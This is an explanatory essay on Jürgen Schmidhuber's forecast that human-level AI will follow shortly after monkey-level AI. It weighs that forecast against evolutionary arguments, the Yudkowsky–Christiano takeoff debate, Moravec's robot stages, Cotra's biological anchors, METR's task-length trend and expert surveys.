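The best biological evidence for a short step is the human brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that it is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size, while a capuchin's has about 3.7 billion. If the extra neurons account for the difference in intelligence, engineers who had built an artificial capuchin would mostly need to scale it up to reach human-level AI.

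In his Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber wrote that the largest LSTMs of 2017 had about a billion connections. He expected cheap LSTMs to match the human cortex, which has more than 100,000 billion, in 25 years. That is a tenfold gain every five years, and at that rate the 23-fold difference between a capuchin and a human would take about seven years, which fits within his "few years or decades". This argument is better than the one from elapsed time because it gives a reason why the step should be short.

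Yudkowsky agrees that the brain's gross anatomy has hardly changed since our split from chimpanzees, but he doubts that size explains most of the difference. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If a fourfold enlargement were enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, into a human, the change should have taken much less time than it did. He thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference. They could still be a small addition to the ape brain, but engineers would have to find them rather than wait for cheaper computers.

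The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. They wrote that animals can learn a great deal from how things look and behave, but only humans reason about abstract relations and hidden causes. The capuchins that kept pushing their food into the trap fit this view well. If it is right, making an artificial capuchin bigger would not give it a human mind, and a machine could match the monkey on every test without being close to a person.

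Others attribute the difference to what people share. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, emphasises symbolic language and technology that accumulates across generations, and calls the gap between modern humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside sexual reproduction. A transition that important could well be hard, even if it took little time.

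The abrupt human advance could also have followed from a modest improvement. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might advance, discusses research on how reliably animals copy skills from each other. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in copying accuracy can thus make culture much more useful, which the essay treats as a possible reason for the advance.

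### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky made Schmidhuber's inference explicitly in 2013. He wrote that if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer over the first stretch than the second. He acknowledged that each stretch could take about eighty years if engineers found the early stages much easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier. He thought this unlikely because he saw no sign of it in the record, and because humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees, so anyone who could build that much of a brain should have little left to do.

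That gap looks wider now. Machines learned to prove theorems before they could reliably find food that had rolled behind a wall, so abilities that evolved later are not always harder to engineer. Human-level AI could still follow animal-level AI very quickly if engineers can combine the reasoning that machines already have with an animal's physical competence, but this would have little to do with how quickly humans evolved from monkeys.

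Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his work on training models from human feedback, disputed the comparison with evolution in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting them for it. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal to reproduce now, regardless of which skills will matter to its distant descendants. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science or at sharing knowledge could therefore go unused for a long time, and progress looked sudden once evolution began to favour such skills. AI developers want useful machines all along, so they should pick up easy improvements as they go, and their progress should be smoother.

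If Christiano is right, the speed of the last step in evolution is a poor guide to what happens after animal-level AI. But he was not predicting a long wait, since even in his "slow" scenario the world economy doubles in four years, and later in one. He disputes the idea of a sudden jump, and Schmidhuber's forecast could be correct without one.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that evolution shaped human brains for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change to an ape's brain can make it capable in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering does not by itself show that engineering will go smoothly.

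Yudkowsky's reply shows that such a change is possible, but not that AI developers will find it just after they reach animal level. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only 50% confidence that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, and 30% that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Researchers can overlook things too, as they did when they largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book, *Perceptrons*.

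Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives another reason to treat the human case as special. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Language and teaching let our ancestors pass on much more of what they learned, so their abilities grew quickly. AI developers have always been able to save and copy a trained network, so they can't expect this to give them a sudden boost once they have built an artificial monkey.

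## How the forecast compares with other timeline arguments

Other researchers have forecast AI by comparing machines with animals, estimating how much computing a brain needs, measuring the length of the tasks machines can finish, or asking experts for a date. Forecasts of animal-level AI and robots have mostly proved too early, whereas people who forecast AI's ability at desk work have tended to move their dates earlier.

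### Lizards, rats, dogs and squirrels

Twenty-five years before Schmidhuber, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a much similar forecast in *The Universal Robot* (1991), and he put dates on it. He expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal minds in four stages of about ten years each. In his example, a robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef. A reptile-level robot would keep banging it until the manufacturer changed the program. A robot at the level of a small mammal would learn from the knocks to use its other hand. A monkey-level robot would simulate the job beforehand and avoid the cabinet from the start, and a human-level robot could also reason about what it was doing.

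In 1999 Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, estimated the computing power for each stage in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Stage | Date given in 1991 | Computing power, as estimated in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS |

Moravec's monkey stage is close to Schmidhuber's animal-level AI, since the robot plans with a world model, and human level follows about ten years later. But Moravec expected a short last step for a different reason. He argued that perceiving and acting are much harder for computers than reasoning, a claim now called Moravec's paradox. He thought that by the time robots reached monkey level, ordinary AI programs would already be superhuman at reasoning, and engineers would only have to join the two. His argument fits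 the machines of 2026, which reason far better than they handle objects, and it doesn't depend on how quickly humans evolved.

Moravec's computing figures start from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Its circuits check about a million patches of the image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, which gives roughly 100 million MIPS. Weight is a crude measure of what nervous tissue does, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this step "a risky extrapolation". On these figures, matching a human brain takes 20 times the computing power of matching a monkey's. If computers doubled in power every year, as Moravec thought they did in the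 1990s, they would go from monkey level to human level in just over four years.

Moravec's early dates were wrong. He expected person-sized robots with the minds of lizards to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners had arrived by then, but no machine could do all of those chores. *Robots*, an undated set of Moravec's slides, puts the lizard stage at 2020 instead.

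Unlike most forecasters, he also said what would count against his forecast. If robots still lacked some animal or human skills once their computers matched the power of a whole brain, his assumption that computing power leads to intelligence would be in doubt. Single graphics chips now perform more than 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, about his figure for a human, but robots still lack a monkey's range of skills. He had already raised that figure tenfold since 1991, so it may still have been too low. The missing part may instead be software, since he expected the simulator for a monkey-level robot to take thousands of programmers.

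In April 2016, three months after Schmidhuber's "couple of years" forecast, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in a talk that one goal "over this next year" was an agent that could do everything a rat can do, as 33rd Square's *Demis Hassabis Looks Towards General Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported. This was an aim rather than a forecast, and he hedged it with "kind of", but people still read it as evidence about timelines. In a forum post, *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, one reader argued that a real rat-level AI within a couple of years would justify expecting everything else much sooner. A commenter replied that DeepMind's big successes, at Go and Atari video games, had come in worlds that a computer can simulate perfectly.

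Eight years later, Hassabis said that an ordinary house cat had much more general intelligence than the AI of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*. The article's headline, however, puts the two at the same level.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching dog-level intelligence, not human-level intelligence, according to the notes to his December 2025 interview on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). If so, the step from dog-level to human-level intelligence should be easier, and LeCun roughly shares Schmidhuber's view that human-level AI is a small step beyond monkey-level AI. He is much less optimistic than Schmidhuber about reaching animal-level intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun says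 that current systems "don't come close" to animals in understanding the physical world and planning, and that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still necessary. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he gives no date.

LeCun and Schmidhuber want to build rather similar machines. LeCun's would learn a world model, plan with it, and show a kind of curiosity by trying actions whose results it could not predict. His main worry is what the model should predict, because a video contains too much detail for a network to predict every pixel. He wants the network to learn a summary that leaves out the unpredictable parts, then predict how the summary will change. Schmidhuber thought in 2017 that researchers already knew in principle how to build monkey-level AI, but nine years later LeCun still treated one of its main components as an open research problem.

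Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, sees an even smaller gap between animals and people than Schmidhuber does. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language was "just a small veneer on the surface". Squirrels learn about the world without school, by trying things and seeing what happens, and he thinks people mostly do the same. Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that Arctic seal hunting is so complicated that people have to learn it by copying their elders. Sutton accepted the seal hunting example but still called culture a small addition to trial and error. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram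 Javed*, he put large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, a larger share than "a small veneer" suggests.

Sutton was talking about understanding intelligence and did not say when anyone would build it. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, quotes his remark in a bolder form, "we'd be almost done", which sounds much more like a forecast.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, doubts that animals are a good model for AI. "We're not building animals," he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, a few weeks after Sutton's interview. A newborn zebra can soon run after its mother because evolution has already supplied most of the skill, so it doesn't have to learn by moving its muscles at random. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, so they first train a network on text from the internet, a step he calls "our crappy evolution". The network learns to imitate people without first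 learning to act like an animal.

If Karpathy is right, human-level AI need not come after animal-level AI. The zebra example also raises a problem for Schmidhuber's approach. He wanted robots to learn like babies, from their own experiments, but a baby starts with what evolution has built into its brain. A robot that starts with much less has more to learn, so a baby's rate of progress may be a poor guide to the robot's. Karpathy still thinks developers could make today's models more animal-like over time, and that they should try.

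### Computing power

Schmidhuber's argument from the falling price of computing doesn't rely on evolution. In Scientific American he said computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941, which could perform roughly one operation a second. Seventy-five years at that rate is 15 factors of ten, which matches the million billion-fold drop in price he gave. He expected neural networks to grow from a billion connections in 2017 to the 100,000 billion of a human cortex, which at the same rate would take until about 2042.

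The rule also implies a date for monkey-level AI, though Schmidhuber did not work it out. If a capuchin, with one twenty-third of our neurons, also has one twenty-third of our connections, a network of that size needs about 4,300 billion connections and should be cheap by about 2035. That is 18 years after he wrote that animal-level AI would arrive "within not so many years". His two arguments therefore do not obviously agree on when monkey-level AI will arrive, though he may have been thinking of an expensive machine, or of a program that needs fewer connections than a brain.

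Networks have grown faster than Schmidhuber's trend, which assumes only that computing gets cheaper, because companies also spent more on them. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion connections in 2020, when cheaper computing alone would have allowed about four billion. Schmidhuber never claimed that size was enough, so 2042 is only a date for the hardware. If that year passes without human-level AI, he can still say the right learning algorithm was missing.

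Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much more detailed estimate in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. While Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a brain, Cotra estimated the computation needed to train an AI, which is much larger.

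One of her anchors is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years. Another anchor is evolution. She estimated that all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, based on how much training a brain-sized network might need.

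The lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10^17. At Schmidhuber's rate, computing would take 85 years to become that much cheaper, so the forecast depends heavily on which anchor one accepts. Language models passed the raw lifetime figure in 2022 without transforming the economy, which is some evidence that the figure was too low. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight.

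In her report, she gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved this to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI that could automate AI research would be enough. In a discussion in late 2023, she expected AI to be capable of nearly all fully remote jobs within about 13 years. That forecast is narrower and excludes the physical work that has delayed Schmidhuber's monkey-level AI.

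### How long a task machines can finish

METR's measurements of AI don't require any assumptions about brains or animals. In March 2025, models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. They can now do the same with tasks that take up to 27 hours, and METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after a little over six more doublings, or about 22 months, in autumn 2028. METR has not predicted this, and a trend this steep may well slow down.

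The trend's great advantage over Schmidhuber's forecast is that it can be tested soon. It implies two more doublings by the summer of 2027, from 27 hours to roughly 108, and if the best models are still at 27 hours by then, the trend no longer holds. But very long tasks are getting difficult to measure, and success half the time is not good enough for many jobs.

METR's figures also provide little evidence about physical work. A model that could complete a programming task that takes a person a year might still be unable to crack a nut with a stone.

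### What experts expect

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when Grace and colleagues asked about fully automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

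The researchers answered in late 2023, before most of the progress described by METR, and would probably give earlier dates now. The survey shows how much a date can depend on what people take "human-level" to mean. It did not ask about animal-level AI, so it can't show whether the researchers agreed with Schmidhuber about monkey-level AI.

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade to make AI agents that could work like an employee or an intern. When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy mentioned his 15 years of watching predictions in the field and said, "it just feels like a decade to me." Schmidhuber's "not so many years" may have come from a similar feeling.

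Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala explained why feelings about AI timelines are hard to trust in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. This did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala, because people become good at predicting things when they get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts, and nobody has ever had feedback on a correct prediction of human-level AI.

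By this standard, Schmidhuber's animal milestone was a good idea, because it divides a long forecast into two parts, and it should be possible to check the first well before the second. Armstrong and Sotala also wanted forecasters to make falsifiable claims and state their assumptions, which he did less well. The table shows what would count against his forecast and some of the others.

| Forecast | Date | What would count against it |
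|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, first part | "A couple of years" from January 2016, later "not so many years" | The 2016 version has already failed; the later one has no clear deadline |
| Schmidhuber, second part | A few years or decades after animal-level AI | Many decades of animal-level AI without human-level AI |
| Moravec | Monkey by 2030, human by 2040 | No monkey-level robot in 2030 |
| LeCun | None | A scaled-up language model that handles the physical world as well as a dog |
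| Cotra | Even odds by about 2040 | No single outcome, since even odds allow for both |
| METR's trend | Doubling every 3.6 months | Little or no growth by summer 2027 |

Schmidhuber could have made the first part of his forecast, monkey-level AI, testable by naming a year and a few tasks. Even a rough target would have helped, such as a robot that learns to crack nuts by itself by 2025. Because he gave neither, supporters can always say that "not so many years" have not yet passed, and critics can keep raising the standard for what counts as monkey-level.

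The second part of the forecast is even harder to test, because it concerns only what happens after animal-level AI arrives. It can't be proved wrong before then, and even a long delay afterward wouldn't contradict it, because the forecast uses the word "may."
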